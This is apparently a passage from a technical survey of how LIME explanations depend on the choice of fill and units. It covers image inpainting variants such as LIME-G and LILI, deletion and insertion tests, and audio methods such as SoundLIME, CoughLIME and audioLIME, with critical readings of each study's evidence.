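Sokol and Flach demonstrate the weakness of mean-colour fill on a photograph that the network Inception v3 labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They divided the photograph into 11 regions and hid all but one. Filling the ten hidden regions with mean colours only lowered the probability to 77%, while filling them with black lowered it to 9%.

Mean colours kept the probability high because they left much of the picture recognisable, as a coarse mosaic of the dog. Backgrounds and out-of-focus areas are often nearly uniform already, so filling them with their mean colour changes them little. Small regions are more uniform than large ones, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Superpixels also tend to follow the edges of objects, so those edges stay visible where neighbouring patches have different mean colours.

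Sokol and Flach (2020) report in *LIMEtree* that the network's two most likely classes for the blackened picture were "Siberian husky" at 59% and "chihuahua" at 17%. The remaining region was enough for the network to predict a dog, though not the right breed, so the 9% does not mean that black removed nearly all evidence of a dog. The fill can therefore change what LIME measures. The other regions may get credit for distinguishing an Eskimo dog from a husky when the fill is black, but almost none when it uses mean colours.

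The same pattern appeared in a larger experiment by Sokol and Flach on 100 ImageNet photographs. They used SLIC to divide each photograph into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 regions, then hid increasing numbers of regions, from none to all, with 20 random selections at each step. They filled the hidden regions with black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each region, or each region's mean colour. They measured the squared change in the probability of the class the network originally predicted.

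Mean colour changed the probability least. The other seven fills gave similar results to one another, and the gap between them and mean colour widened as the number of regions grew. Sokol and Flach conclude that users should avoid mean-colour fill. Their measure supports this only in part, because it can't separate the loss of evidence from the network's reaction to a strange picture. A fill could therefore score very well just by making photographs look unnatural.

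Two fixed colours can lower the score by the same amount on average and still lead LIME to rank different patches highest. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each pair of colours, they compared the highest-ranked patches of the same photograph, averaging over 10,000 photographs. The lists agreed little better than random ones. The experiment estimated coefficients for 196 small patches from only 1,000 copies, so the disagreement may be smaller with fewer units.

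Blur is a compromise because it keeps the colours and rough shapes of the original. Jain and colleagues found that it distorted ResNet's predictions less than a fixed colour did, but they could still roughly recognise objects in completely blurred photographs. Classifiers can also recognise blurred objects. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) blurred 2,000 whole photographs, and a network still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

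### Filling regions with generated content

An inpainter is a network that takes a picture and a mask marking a gap in it, and fills the gap with plausible content. Agarwal and Nguyen used one to solve a problem with grey fill. In one of their examples, a classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.832 for a photograph of a freight car. The probability fell to 0.003 when parts of the background were made grey, even though the car was still visible. LIME would attribute that fall to the loss of the background, but the grey patches themselves may have caused it.

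They first tested how well different fills remove an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole, and counted how often Inception-v3 still named the right species.

| What replaced the bird | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurred birds were three times as recognisable as inpainted ones and grey birds 1.5 times, although Agarwal and Nguyen write that both were three times as recognisable. Noise lowered accuracy most, even though the bird's outline was still visible, so low accuracy alone doesn't make a fill good. The argument for inpainting is that it lowered accuracy nearly as much while keeping the picture realistic.

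Their method, LIME-G, runs LIME as usual but uses an inpainter called DeepFill to fill all the hidden regions of each copy. They compared it with grey-filled LIME on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. To test whether the explanations pointed to the object, they turned each explanation into a box and compared it with one people had drawn around the object. LIME-G missed slightly less often, in 26.6% of cases against 28.1% for grey-filled LIME. Like the comparisons with human rationales, this doesn't test whether explanations are faithful to the classifier.

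The gain in stability was larger. Agarwal and Nguyen explained each of 1,000 photographs five times, with 500 new copies each time, and compared the rankings. With 50 regions, the average rank correlation rose from 0.57 for LIME to 0.67 for LIME-G, and with 150 regions from 0.16 to 0.38. The grey copies often had scores near zero whichever regions were missing, so the surrogate had little to learn from. In a separate sample of 100,000 grey copies, the classifier assigned about a fifth to just three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom. It spread the inpainted copies almost evenly over the classes. Plain LIME was steadier, however, on many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

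*Inpainting Insights*, from July 2026, replaces DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainter that can fill large gaps. The motivating example is a photograph of a sticking plaster, in which LIME failed to rank the plaster first with any of eight simple fills, including black and the mean colour of the neighbouring regions. The new method, LILI, ranked it first. LILI changes only the way LIME makes its copies:

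1. Divide the picture into superpixels with quickshift.
2. Widen the outline of each superpixel by a margin of up to 8 pixels.
3. Draw a mask and combine the widened areas of all the superpixels it hides.
4. Have LaMa fill the combined area.

The margin is needed because quickshift often leaves thin slivers of an object outside the region that contains it. In a photograph of three rose hips, LaMa used these slivers to paint the hips back almost exactly. With a margin of 8 pixels, it painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply. However, LaMa then also paints over the edges of neighbouring regions that the mask marks as kept, so a 1 in the mask no longer means the whole region is intact.

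The experiments compared LILI with LIME-G and with LIME's mean-colour fill, using InceptionV3 as the classifier.

| Measure | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency score without a margin (lower is better) | −1.625 | −1.637 | −1.766 |
| Best saliency score with a margin | not tested | −1.744 | −1.816 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
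| Seconds per explanation without a margin | 4.4 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

The first row is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's internal features for two sets of pictures, here 10,000 real photographs and 50,000 perturbed copies of them. LIME-G's copies were further from real photographs than the mean-colour ones, so using a generator doesn't guarantee realism. The distance also doesn't measure whether a fill hides anything. An inpainter that restored every region perfectly would have a distance near zero, but its copies would match the originals, so LIME couldn't use them to measure any region's effect.

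The saliency score is useful because it needs no fill. The test crops the smallest rectangle that contains the regions above some level of importance, enlarges it to full size and runs the classifier on it. If the rectangle covers a share $a$ of the picture and the classifier gives it a probability $p$ for the class, the score is

$$s=\log\bigl(\max(a,0.05)\bigr)-\log p .$$

A small crop that keeps the prediction gives a low score. LILI's best average score is 0.19 lower than LIME's, equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. This gain is modest for a test on 100 photographs. Scores varied much more than that between photographs, and the best margin, 3 pixels, was chosen using the same photographs. With a margin of 8 pixels, the one that removed the rose hips, LILI scored worse than with no margin.

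LIME-G was now less stable than LIME, which seems to contradict the earlier results, but the two comparisons used different versions of LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen's grey copies had very low scores, while mean-colour copies stay closer to the original and probably keep more informative scores. *Inpainting Insights* suggests another reason. A simple fill always paints a region the same way, but an inpainter's fill depends on which other regions are missing. This adds variation that the surrogate can't attribute to any single region.

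### When the generator restores the evidence

An inpainter fills a hidden region based on its surroundings, so it may put back the evidence that LIME removed. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the husky and the snow. If a classifier relies only on snow and LIME hides part of it, the inpainter paints more snow in the gap. It also paints snow over the dog when LIME hides the dog, which strengthens the evidence.

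The choice of fill can severely affect the coefficients. Suppose a picture has four equal regions, three of snow and one of a dog, and the classifier's score is the share of the picture covered by snow. The original scores 0.75. With grey fill, each snow region gets a coefficient of +0.25 and the dog gets 0, which correctly describes the classifier. With an inpainter that always paints snow, every copy without the dog scores 1 and every copy with it scores 0.75. The snow regions then get 0 and the dog gets −0.25, so the user would see no sign that the classifier relies on snow.

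LILI's margin doesn't help here. It hides leftover slivers of an object, but the rest of the snowfield stays visible, so the inpainter still tends to fill the gap with snow. Hiding all the snow together might work if the inpainter then painted something else, but LIME's random masks rarely hide all of it when it covers many regions. Even when they do, the result depends on what the inpainter paints around the dog. When Agarwal and Nguyen had DeepFill replace everything around a bird, it put feathers and beaks into the background.

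As with infilled words, the coefficient measures what a unit adds to what its context already suggests. Infilling suits a small object on an unrelated background, such as the sticking plaster, but it is a poor way to look for shortcuts in the background.

### Why insertion and deletion scores don't settle the choice

Researchers often compare explanations with deletion tests, which hide the most important pixels first, and insertion tests, which restore them first to a picture that contains only the fill. With a good explanation, the classifier's score falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. The choice of fill varies between papers. *EvalAttAI* (2023) uses the average colour of the dataset, *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses a blurred copy of the image, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) starts insertion from black.

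An explanation can therefore do better on a test because both use the same fill. In the example with snow and fur, LIME ranks the snow first with black fill and the fur first with mean-colour fill. The table shows the classifier's score with nothing hidden, with one region hidden and with both hidden.

| Fill in the deletion test | Snow hidden first | Fur hidden first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.8, 1.2, 0 | 2.8, 1.6, 0 |
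| Each region's mean colour | 2.8, 2.8, 2.4 | 2.8, 2.4, 2.4 |

Each version of LIME does best on the test that hides regions with the same fill it uses. This is true for any linear classifier when the regions are equal in size, because a region's LIME coefficient is exactly how much the score falls when the test hides that region with the same fill.

Picard and colleagues prove a related result for single pixels. If the deletion test sets pixels to zero, the best order for a linear model depends on each pixel's weight times its value. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1, the best order depends on the weights alone. Their proof gets this second order backwards. The noise raises pixel values on average, so changing the pixels with the smallest weights first, not the largest, keeps the score lowest. Their conclusion that the best order depends on the fill still holds.

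It also holds for real networks. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 explanation methods on ResNet50 and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill. The insertion ranking was steadier, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from anything in the training data. The score therefore mostly reflected how the network handles such pictures. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score did not remove the dependence on the fill. Pihlgren and Främling used a similar difference to compare grids with SLIC.

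*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers the deletion test because it starts from the real image, but notes that deletion favours sharply focused maps while insertion favours more spread-out ones. A comparison of fills using either test could therefore reflect how concentrated the explanations are.

The fill can affect the prediction so much that it makes little difference which patches are hidden. Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches of ResNet-50's input ranked highest by its own LIME explanation, by those of a second ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and by a random ranking. The prediction changed about equally often in all four cases. When they tested the transformer by dropping tokens instead, following its own explanation changed the prediction most often, and following the random ranking had little effect. ResNet-50's own explanation also had the most effect after they retrained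 the network on images with half the patches blacked out, but that result describes the retrained network, not the original.

Some results are still useful despite the circularity. On ImageNet, LIME-G had a better (lower) deletion score than LIME, 0.117 against 0.136, in a test that set pixels to zero. This result is more convincing because the test should have favoured LIME, whose grey fill is much closer to zeroed pixels than generated content is. But the score only measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of zeroing pixels, so a classifier that relies on snow would need a separate check.

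Picard and colleagues also looked for a better fill. The simple fills they tested either left much of the information in place or produced images very unlike the training data. Many also weren't neutral, since ResNet50 often confidently predicted a class for an image made only of the fill. They therefore computed a fill image for each network that brings the features just before its last layer close to zero. This fill removed more information than the simple ones when the resulting images were equally unlike the training data. However, computing it requires the network's gradients, and they tested it in scoring explanations, not in LIME itself.

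Running the classifier one extra time, on a copy of the image with every region hidden, tests whether a fill is neutral. If the original class still gets a high probability, the fill has left evidence in place. If the classifier confidently predicts another class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", the fill has added evidence for that class. The check works for grey, black and mean colours, but not for an inpainter, which needs some visible surroundings to fill in a region.

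## Audio: dividing sound by time and frequency

Many audio classifiers take an image of the sound as input, so the image version of LIME runs on them unchanged. Its explanations are hard to interpret, though, because a region of the image seldom corresponds to one sound. Researchers have tried other units, including time slices, frequency bands, single coughs and spoken words.

### Waveforms and spectrograms

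A microphone records changes in air pressure as a waveform, a list of numbers, often 22,050 or 44,100 per second. To make a spectrogram, software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and computes the energy in each frame at each frequency. Many classifiers use a mel spectrogram, which groups the frequencies into bands that are wider at higher frequencies, roughly as human hearing does. They usually also take the logarithm of the energy. The singing-voice detectors in several studies below turn 1.6 seconds of sound, about 36,000 numbers, into a grid of 115 frames by 80 bands.

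Sounds add together, whereas in a photograph an object in front hides whatever is behind it, so most pixels show a single object. Suppose a singer holds a note at 220 Hz while a violin plays one at 330 Hz. Each note also contains harmonics, which are tones at multiples of its frequency, and both notes have one at 660 Hz. A patch of the spectrogram around 660 Hz therefore contains energy from both, so LIME can't hide one without the other.

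An algorithm that groups pixels by brightness also tends to split one note in a spectrogram into several stripes, one per harmonic. If a classifier can recognise the note from any one of eight stripes, hiding a stripe has no effect while another remains. When LIME hides each stripe half the time and weights all copies equally, each stripe gets a coefficient of 1/128, the probability that the other seven are all missing. Every stripe therefore looks unimportant, even though the score depends entirely on the note.

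Patches are also hard to play back. A spectrogram records how strong each frequency is but not its phase (the point the wave has reached in its cycle), and software needs both to rebuild the sound. Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) point out in *LMAC-TD* that borrowing the phase of the full recording causes artifacts, so they train a network to produce the explanation as a waveform instead. *audioLIME* (2020) avoids patches by first separating the recording into its sources.

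### SoundLIME and the singing-voice tests

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2017) introduced SoundLIME, which replaces superpixels with three kinds of segment. A time segment contains all frequencies for a short period, and a frequency segment contains one frequency or band for the whole recording. A time-frequency segment is a rectangular block of the spectrogram. SoundLIME sets hidden segments to zero and otherwise works like LIME.

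Time segments are the easiest to check by ear, although they must last at least 100 milliseconds to be clearly audible. Each segment contains every sound in that interval, so if a singer and a band perform together throughout, a time segment cannot show which of them the classifier used.

The first experiment used SoundLIME to explain a decision tree and a random forest that detect singing in one-second excerpts of music. The tree was right 71.4% of the time and the forest 76.3%, while always answering "singing" would have been right 57.5% of the time. SoundLIME divided each excerpt into ten segments, made 1,000 perturbed copies and reported the three most influential segments. In one excerpt, only the first four segments contained singing, and in another, only the last four did. The tree's top three segments included one with singing in each excerpt, while the forest's included two in one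 excerpt and three in the other. Three segments chosen at random would include an average of 1.2 with singing.

Mishra and colleagues concluded that the tree doesn't generalise. After listening to its top segments, they suspected that it responds to the onsets of instruments. This is plausible, but two excerpts from one song are weak evidence. The features also complicate the test, because both classifiers use medians and standard deviations over the whole second. Silencing a segment changes these values, so its coefficient may partly reflect the silent gap rather than the sound removed.

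The SoundLIME researchers also explained a convolutional network's predictions, using 24 blocks (six in time by four in frequency) and 2,000 perturbed copies. In an excerpt with singing in the first 900 milliseconds, the top three blocks all contained singing, and the blocks that counted against a prediction of singing came later. For 1,349 other excerpts, the researchers compared SoundLIME with a saliency map, which uses the network's gradients to mark influential points of the spectrogram. On average, 46.5% of the marked points lay inside SoundLIME's top three blocks. This is well above chance, since those blocks cover only an eighth of the spectrogram, but the overlap ranged from under 10% to 100% across excerpts. The comparison could not show which method was right when they disagreed.

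### Zeros, noise and averages

Setting part of a waveform to zero silences it, but setting part of a spectrogram to zero can instead give it the average level. The singing-voice network, for example, receives log energies scaled so that each band averages zero over the training data. If a band has an average log energy of −4, a standard deviation of 2 and a value of −10 in silence, scaling turns silence into (−10 + 4)/2 = −3 and the average into zero. Filling a quiet passage with zeros would therefore make it louder.

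Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, tested how much the content used to fill hidden segments matters. They used zeros, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's average value, or random noise. For eight excerpts, they listed the top three segments under each fill. In seven of the eight, no segment appeared in all five lists. On 1,800 further excerpts, the explanations produced with zeros and with the excerpt's average agreed best, probably because both fills put a medium level of energy into the gap.

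To find out which fill gave the most accurate explanations, they built excerpts from seven segments of instrumental music and three of isolated singing from the same song. They kept the 656 excerpts in which the network detected singing and checked whether SoundLIME's top three segments were the three with singing. The last row of the table gives the result expected from guessing.

| Fill | All three segments correct | At least two correct |
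|---|---|---|
| Average of the excerpt | 34% | 84% |
| Zeros | 24% | 81% |
| Noise | 18% | 80% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7% | 63% |
| Random choice | 0.8% | 18% |

The lowest value, which is the closest to real silence, did worst. Silence in the middle of a song is unusual, so the network may respond to the gap itself. The average did best for audio, although it worked poorly for images because it left too much of the picture recognisable. An average over a whole excerpt removes the pattern within a segment more thoroughly than the mean colour of a small superpixel does.

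The percentages for complete matches are probably too low. The network estimates whether the middle of the excerpt contains singing and uses the rest as context, so a sung segment near the edge may matter less than the test assumes. The excerpts were also unlike the training songs, in which voices and instruments usually sound together.

The 2017 experiments had used 1,000 perturbed copies as a reasonable compromise between stability and running time, but Mishra and colleagues found that the top three segments in these explanations became stable only at about 50,000. Ten segments allow only 1,024 (2¹⁰) different masks. Running the classifier once on each would take about 2% as many queries and, with a fixed fill, would give the same explanation every time.

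### Testing blocks against a planted cause

Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, tested LIME with adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small added change that people hardly notice but that reverses a classifier's decision. They altered excerpts so that a singing-voice detector gave the wrong answer, then ran LIME on the altered versions with 20 time-frequency blocks, 8,192 copies and average fill. Next, they added to the original excerpt only the part of the change that fell within LIME's top three blocks. If those blocks were responsible for the wrong answer, this partial change should have reproduced it.

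It was enough in only 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the direction of the error and on whether the researchers had altered the waveform or the spectrogram. Choosing the blocks where the added change was strongest worked better for almost every number of blocks. In a simpler version with one altered block, LIME ranked that block first less than half the time. That is much better than the 5% expected by chance, but a user who sees only the top block would usually be misled about the cause of the error.

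The test is somewhat unfair to LIME. When LIME hides a block, it removes both the planted change and the music underneath, so a block can get a large coefficient because of the music. To isolate the planted change, LIME would have to replace the block with the unaltered version, which a real user doesn't have. The result still matters to anyone who wants to know what caused a mistake, because a whole block can have a very different effect from one detail within it.

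Praher and colleagues also drew conspicuous symbols on spectrograms until the detector predicted singing, and LIME found these symbols easily. A demonstration using only such obvious causes would therefore have made LIME look more reliable than it was. R² didn't help identify bad explanations, because it was only slightly higher on average for correct ones and the two ranges overlapped heavily.

### Segments for ragas, coughs and emotions

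Later studies adapted the segments to the type of sound. Singh and Arora (2024), in *Explainable Deep Learning Analysis for Raga Identification in Indian Art Music*, explained a network that identifies ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music. Its input was a chromagram, which resembles a spectrogram but adds together all octaves of the same note. They divided each 30-second clip into 30 one-second segments and made 150 copies, or five per segment.

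A music expert marked the passages that identify the raga in 47 clips that the network had classified correctly. LIME's top second fell within a marked passage in 68% of clips, compared with 61% for Grad-CAM++, a method that uses the network's gradients. That is a difference of about three clips. For the top ten seconds, the figures were 54% and 55%. Singh and Arora take this as evidence that the network relies on musically meaningful passages, but the expert had chosen clips with roughly 5 to 17 seconds of such material, so segments picked at random would fall within it between about 17% and 57% of the time. Without the average length of the marked passages, it is hard to tell how far above chance 54% is.

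Coughs don't start and stop at regular intervals, so equal segments can cut one in half. Wullenweber, Akman and Schuller, in *CoughLIME* (2022), instead place the boundaries by loudness, in three steps:

1. Measure the power of the recording over time and round it to the nearest 10 decibels.
2. Find the points where the rounded power reaches a local minimum.
3. Start a new unit at each minimum that is below a threshold, 75 decibels in the experiments.

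The rounding prevents small fluctuations from creating many tiny units, and the threshold keeps a brief dip from splitting a cough into separate units. The number of units therefore varies between recordings.

They tested the units on a network that detects COVID-19 from coughs, using 218 recordings. They silenced units in order of importance and, for comparison, at random, and plotted how often the predicted class stayed the same. The score is the area between the two curves as a share of the whole graph, and higher is better. Loudness units scored 19.5%, equal time segments 13.3%, frequency bands 9.4%, loudness combined with frequency bands 5.7%, and recurring patterns in the spectrogram 4.1%.

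The ranking suggests that complete coughs are better units than pieces of coughs, but unit length may explain part of the result. The test hides the same percentage of units for every method, and loudness units vary in length. If the top unit is one long cough, silencing it removes more sound than silencing an average unit, which widens the gap from random order. None of these scores shows that the detector relies on signs of disease.

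In *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift*, Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das (2025) used frequency bands to explain classifiers that recognize emotion in speech. Their method, EmoLIME, divides the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz into eight equal bands. They explained two kinds of classifier, one with hand-designed acoustic features and one with features from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network. They trained both kinds separately on each of three collections of acted speech, one in German and two in English.

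For each emotion, they compared the coefficients from ten recordings. They found no significant difference in 8 of 12 tests between the two kinds of classifier on the same collection, but in only 9 of 24 tests between collections. They conclude that EmoLIME is less robust to distribution shift, which here means differences between collections in speakers, language and recording. However, each collection had its own classifier, and if these classifiers learned to use different frequencies, faithful explanations should differ too. With only ten recordings per group, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that two sets of explanations match.

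The bands are too wide to isolate pitch. The fundamental frequency of adult voices, which determines their pitch, is about 90 to 255 Hz, entirely within the lowest band. Even a low voice has harmonics at 3,000 Hz, although Hjuler and colleagues describe the upper bands as high-pitched sounds and link them to happiness. A large coefficient for the band containing 3,000 Hz shows that energy there affected the score, but that energy could come from the tone of the voice, consonants or background noise.

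### Scoring explanations against labelled events

Bolaños and colleagues' benchmark, unlike most of these studies, had an independent record of where the important sound was. They cut recordings into 100-millisecond segments and hid runs of one, three or five neighbouring segments until 20%, 30% or 40% of the recording was hidden. Each explanation used 3,000 perturbed copies. The surrogates predicted the log-odds of the detected class, $\log(P/(1-P))$, which keep changing even when the probability $P$ is close to 1.

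Hiding runs of consecutive segments is useful because an event often lasts longer than one segment, and a long enough run can cover all of it. If a word covers five segments and LIME hides each segment independently with probability 0.3, it hides the entire word in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of copies, which is about 7 out of 3,000. In the other copies, the classifier may still recognise the word from the segments that remain, so the surrogate gets little information about the word's full effect.

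The benchmark's score is the AUC, here the probability that a segment inside the event ranks above one outside it. Scores for the word "little" were nearly perfect, so Bolaños and colleagues suggested that explanations could locate events in recordings without time labels. Scores for the drum hits were lower at first, but the labels included the nearly silent end of each hit, while most of the energy is at the start. When the researchers counted only the first 0.25 seconds of each hit, the best method scored very close to 1.0 and the ranking of methods stayed the same.

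The random forests that did best produce importance values that measure how much each segment helps to predict the score. These values are never negative, so unlike linear coefficients, a curve of them can't show whether a segment counted for or against the class.

Bolaños and colleagues also created a shortcut by adding coughs to every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech, then trained a network on the result. Its AUC for detecting happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which suggests that it had learned to use the coughs. The forest explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In the published example, however, a network trained without added coughs also gave the cough some importance, although it relied mainly on the word "great". A visible peak at a cough is therefore not enough to show that a network learned a shortcut from its training data. The height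 of the peak relative to the rest of the curve was more informative.

A deletion test, which needs no time labels, ranked SHAP first on the drum recordings, while the AUC ranked it last. The AUC is more convincing here because the network counted drum hits with 97% accuracy, which would be difficult without using the sound of the hits. Like agreement with human rationales, the AUC is less suitable for a classifier that may rely on a shortcut.

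### Frames, phonemes and words

Speech can be divided into frames, phonemes or words. *Frames* are slices of fixed length, *phonemes* are the individual sounds of a language, such as the "d" in "dark", and words are what most users would want to see. *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) used frames to explain the transcriptions of three speech recognisers for 100 recordings. One of its quality measures was how many frames the explanations of different recognisers had in common. High agreement is hard to interpret, since two recognisers may use different parts of the same recording.

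Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, tested explanations of single phonemes whose true positions linguists had marked, using recordings of 630 people speaking the same sentence. A recogniser outputs a sequence rather than one class, so they gave each phoneme a yes-or-no label for whether it still appeared in the right place after part of the recording was silenced. LIME then ranked the segments by their effect on that label.

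The researchers compared ordinary LIME, which silences segments anywhere in the sentence, with two versions that use a sliding window. The window moves along the recording one segment at a time, and each altered copy silences only segments inside it. One version used the segments marked by the linguists, and the other used equal segments of 70 milliseconds. The table shows how often the phoneme's true position was among the top-ranked segments.

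| Position of the true segment | LIME | Window, linguists' segments | Window, 70 ms segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 49% | 86% |
| In the top three | 62% | 76% | 96% |
| In the top five | 67% | 83% | 97% |

The first two columns use the same segments, so the improvement between them comes from the window. Suppose the recogniser gets a phoneme right only if the phoneme's own segment and both neighbours are audible. If LIME keeps each segment with probability 0.5, the recogniser gets the phoneme right in a quarter of the copies that keep its own segment and in none of the others, so that segment's coefficient is about 0.25. Raising the probability to 0.9 raises the coefficient to 0.9² = 0.81, which is much easier to distinguish from chance variation. A window has a similar effect because most of the sentence stays intact in every copy. It also keeps distant gaps from disturbing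 the recogniser while LIME tests the segments near the phoneme.

The much larger improvement in the last column is partly due to the scoring. Nearly 40% of the true segments overlapped more than one 70-millisecond segment, and finding any one of those 70-millisecond segments counted as a success. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes high scores easier to get. The results therefore support using a window more clearly than using equal segments.

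A window suits phonemes because the evidence for a phoneme is usually close to it in time. It would work poorly for a classifier that could use either of two distant cues. In "The heating is too low, turn up the heat", either "heating" or "heat" might be enough to identify the topic. A short window never hides both words, so each would seem unimportant.

### Whole words and the pauses between them

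For tasks that depend on meaning, *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2024) uses words as units. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording and finds when each word starts and ends. The method then silences words, either one at a time or, with LIME, in random combinations. It silences words instead of cutting them out because a shorter recording could itself affect the classifier.

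An earlier version, by Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), uses the command "Turn up the bedroom heat" as an example. Silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the location "bedroom" by 0.997, and silencing "up" lowered that of the action "increase" by 0.545. Silencing "the" also lowered the probability of "increase", by 0.260, although the word does not indicate the action. The cut may have removed the end of "up", since sounds run together in speech, or the gap itself may have affected the classifier's output.

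The earlier version also tested the scores obtained by silencing one word at a time. Silencing the top-ranked words lowered the probability of the predicted action by 0.619 on average, compared with 0.294 for randomly ranked words. When only the top-ranked words remained, the probability fell by 0.158 for actions and 0.311 for emotions. Single words seem to account for less of an emotion prediction than of an action prediction, as expected if the sound of the whole sentence also conveys emotion.

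Pastor and colleagues don't treat pauses as units in this method because they assume pauses don't affect the classification. This is reasonable for spoken commands but risky when looking for shortcuts. If one of the coughs in the benchmark by Bolaños and colleagues fell between two words, it would stay in every copy, so it could never get a coefficient. Equal time segments would include it. Transcription can also introduce errors. The software got about 2% of words wrong in the English commands and 16% in the emotional speech.

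### Pitch, speed and background noise

Some properties of speech run through a whole recording, so no segment contains them. Silencing a word removes its meaning, pitch and loudness together. Pastor and colleagues therefore score such properties separately, by changing one of them throughout the recording and leaving the words in place. They raise or lower the pitch, change the speed, or add noise or reverberation at several strengths. The score for property $p$ is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class:

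$$r(x,p)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(f(x)-f(\tilde x_i)\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the original recording and $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_t$ are the $t$ altered versions. There are no masks and there is no surrogate, so this is a companion to LIME and not a version of it.

In the example command, the classifier's predictions changed only when the pitch was shifted by three semitones or more. Across the English commands, added noise had the largest average effect, lowering the probability by 0.37 for actions, 0.43 for objects and 0.21 for locations. Pitch changes lowered it by at most 0.12.

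These figures don't show that noise matters more to the classifier than pitch, because semitones and noise levels have no common scale. The score also depends on how strongly the researchers alter the sound. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", raised pitch scored 0 for the location in the 2023 version and 0.33 in the 2024 version. The scores for the words were identical in both, so the difference probably comes from the range of pitch changes. The results for each strength are more useful than the average because they show how large a change the classifier can tolerate.

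## Audio: switching separated instruments and voices on and off

audioLIME uses whole instruments and voices as units instead of pieces of a spectrogram. Separation software first estimates how each source in a recording would sound alone. LIME then removes these sounds from the mix in different combinations.

### Adding sources back together

*audioLIME* explains the output of music taggers, networks that label songs with tags such as "rock" or "female vocalist". The method has five steps.

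1. Separate the recording into sources, for example vocals, drums, bass, piano and everything else. The paper uses a program called Spleeter.
2. Cut each source into time segments. Five sources and four segments make 20 units.
3. For each mask, add the waveforms of the kept units to make a perturbed copy.
4. Run the tagger on the copies and fit a linear surrogate as usual.
5. Play the units with the largest positive coefficients.

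If $s_j$ is the waveform of unit $j$, the copy for mask $z$ is

$$x_z=\sum_j z_j s_j .$$

A switched-off unit adds nothing to this sum, and the other sources keep playing, so most copies sound like the same song with an instrument muted. Each copy is a waveform, so the method works with taggers that take either waveforms or spectrograms as input.

Adding sources also solves the problem of overlapping notes, because a separator can divide the energy at a shared frequency between a singer and a violin. One common rule gives each sound a share proportional to its squared estimated strength. If the singer is three times as strong as the violin at that frequency, the singer gets 90% of the energy and the violin 10%. *AnomSep* (Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in the first stage of a system that detects unusual sounds. All the harmonics of a note can also belong to one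 unit, so the note's importance is no longer split between them.

Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, leave out the time segments because their clips last only two or three seconds. The remaining four to six units give at most 64 masks, so they run the classifier on every mask and get the same explanation each time. An earlier method with about 300 spectrogram regions used 50,000 perturbed copies per explanation. The separated sources may not add up exactly to the recording, so in some tests they treat the leftover sound as another unit, but this makes almost no difference.

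### A planted drum shortcut

To test whether audioLIME finds a known cause, Haunschmid and colleagues made a musical version of the wolf and husky experiment. They trained networks to tell guitar from piano on mixes in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. They built the mixes from Slakh2100, a collection of songs with a separate track for each instrument, so they could control which instruments each mix contained. They trained ten networks on mixes that also had bass, and ten on mixes that also had bass and strings.

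The networks learned the shortcut. The first ten averaged 99.9% accuracy on new mixes with the same pairing, but only 12.6% when the drums accompanied the piano instead. For the second ten, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6%.

audioLIME ranked the drums first in 99.4% to 100% of the cases where a network heard piano with drums and answered "guitar". Random guessing among four to six units would do so in about 17% to 25%. The result was nearly the same with the original tracks as with two kinds of separator, so errors in separation did not matter here. But the cause was an entire source, and drums sound very different from the other instruments. The test does not show how audioLIME copes with a subtle cause, or with two similar instruments that a separator confuses.

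The researchers also explained untrained networks with random weights, and no instrument stood out in the same way. This rules out a fixed preference for drums in the explanation method. A method that gets its coefficients from the classifier's outputs easily passes this check, but some gradient-based methods fail it.

### Tests on music taggers

In another test, *audioLIME* explained two taggers on 100 songs, 20 for each of five common tags. One tagger takes a 29-second spectrogram and the other a 3.69-second waveform. The researchers gave each tagger only the top units from an explanation and checked whether it still chose the same tag. The taggers kept the same tag more often with audioLIME's units than with SoundLIME's segments or with random units that had positive coefficients.

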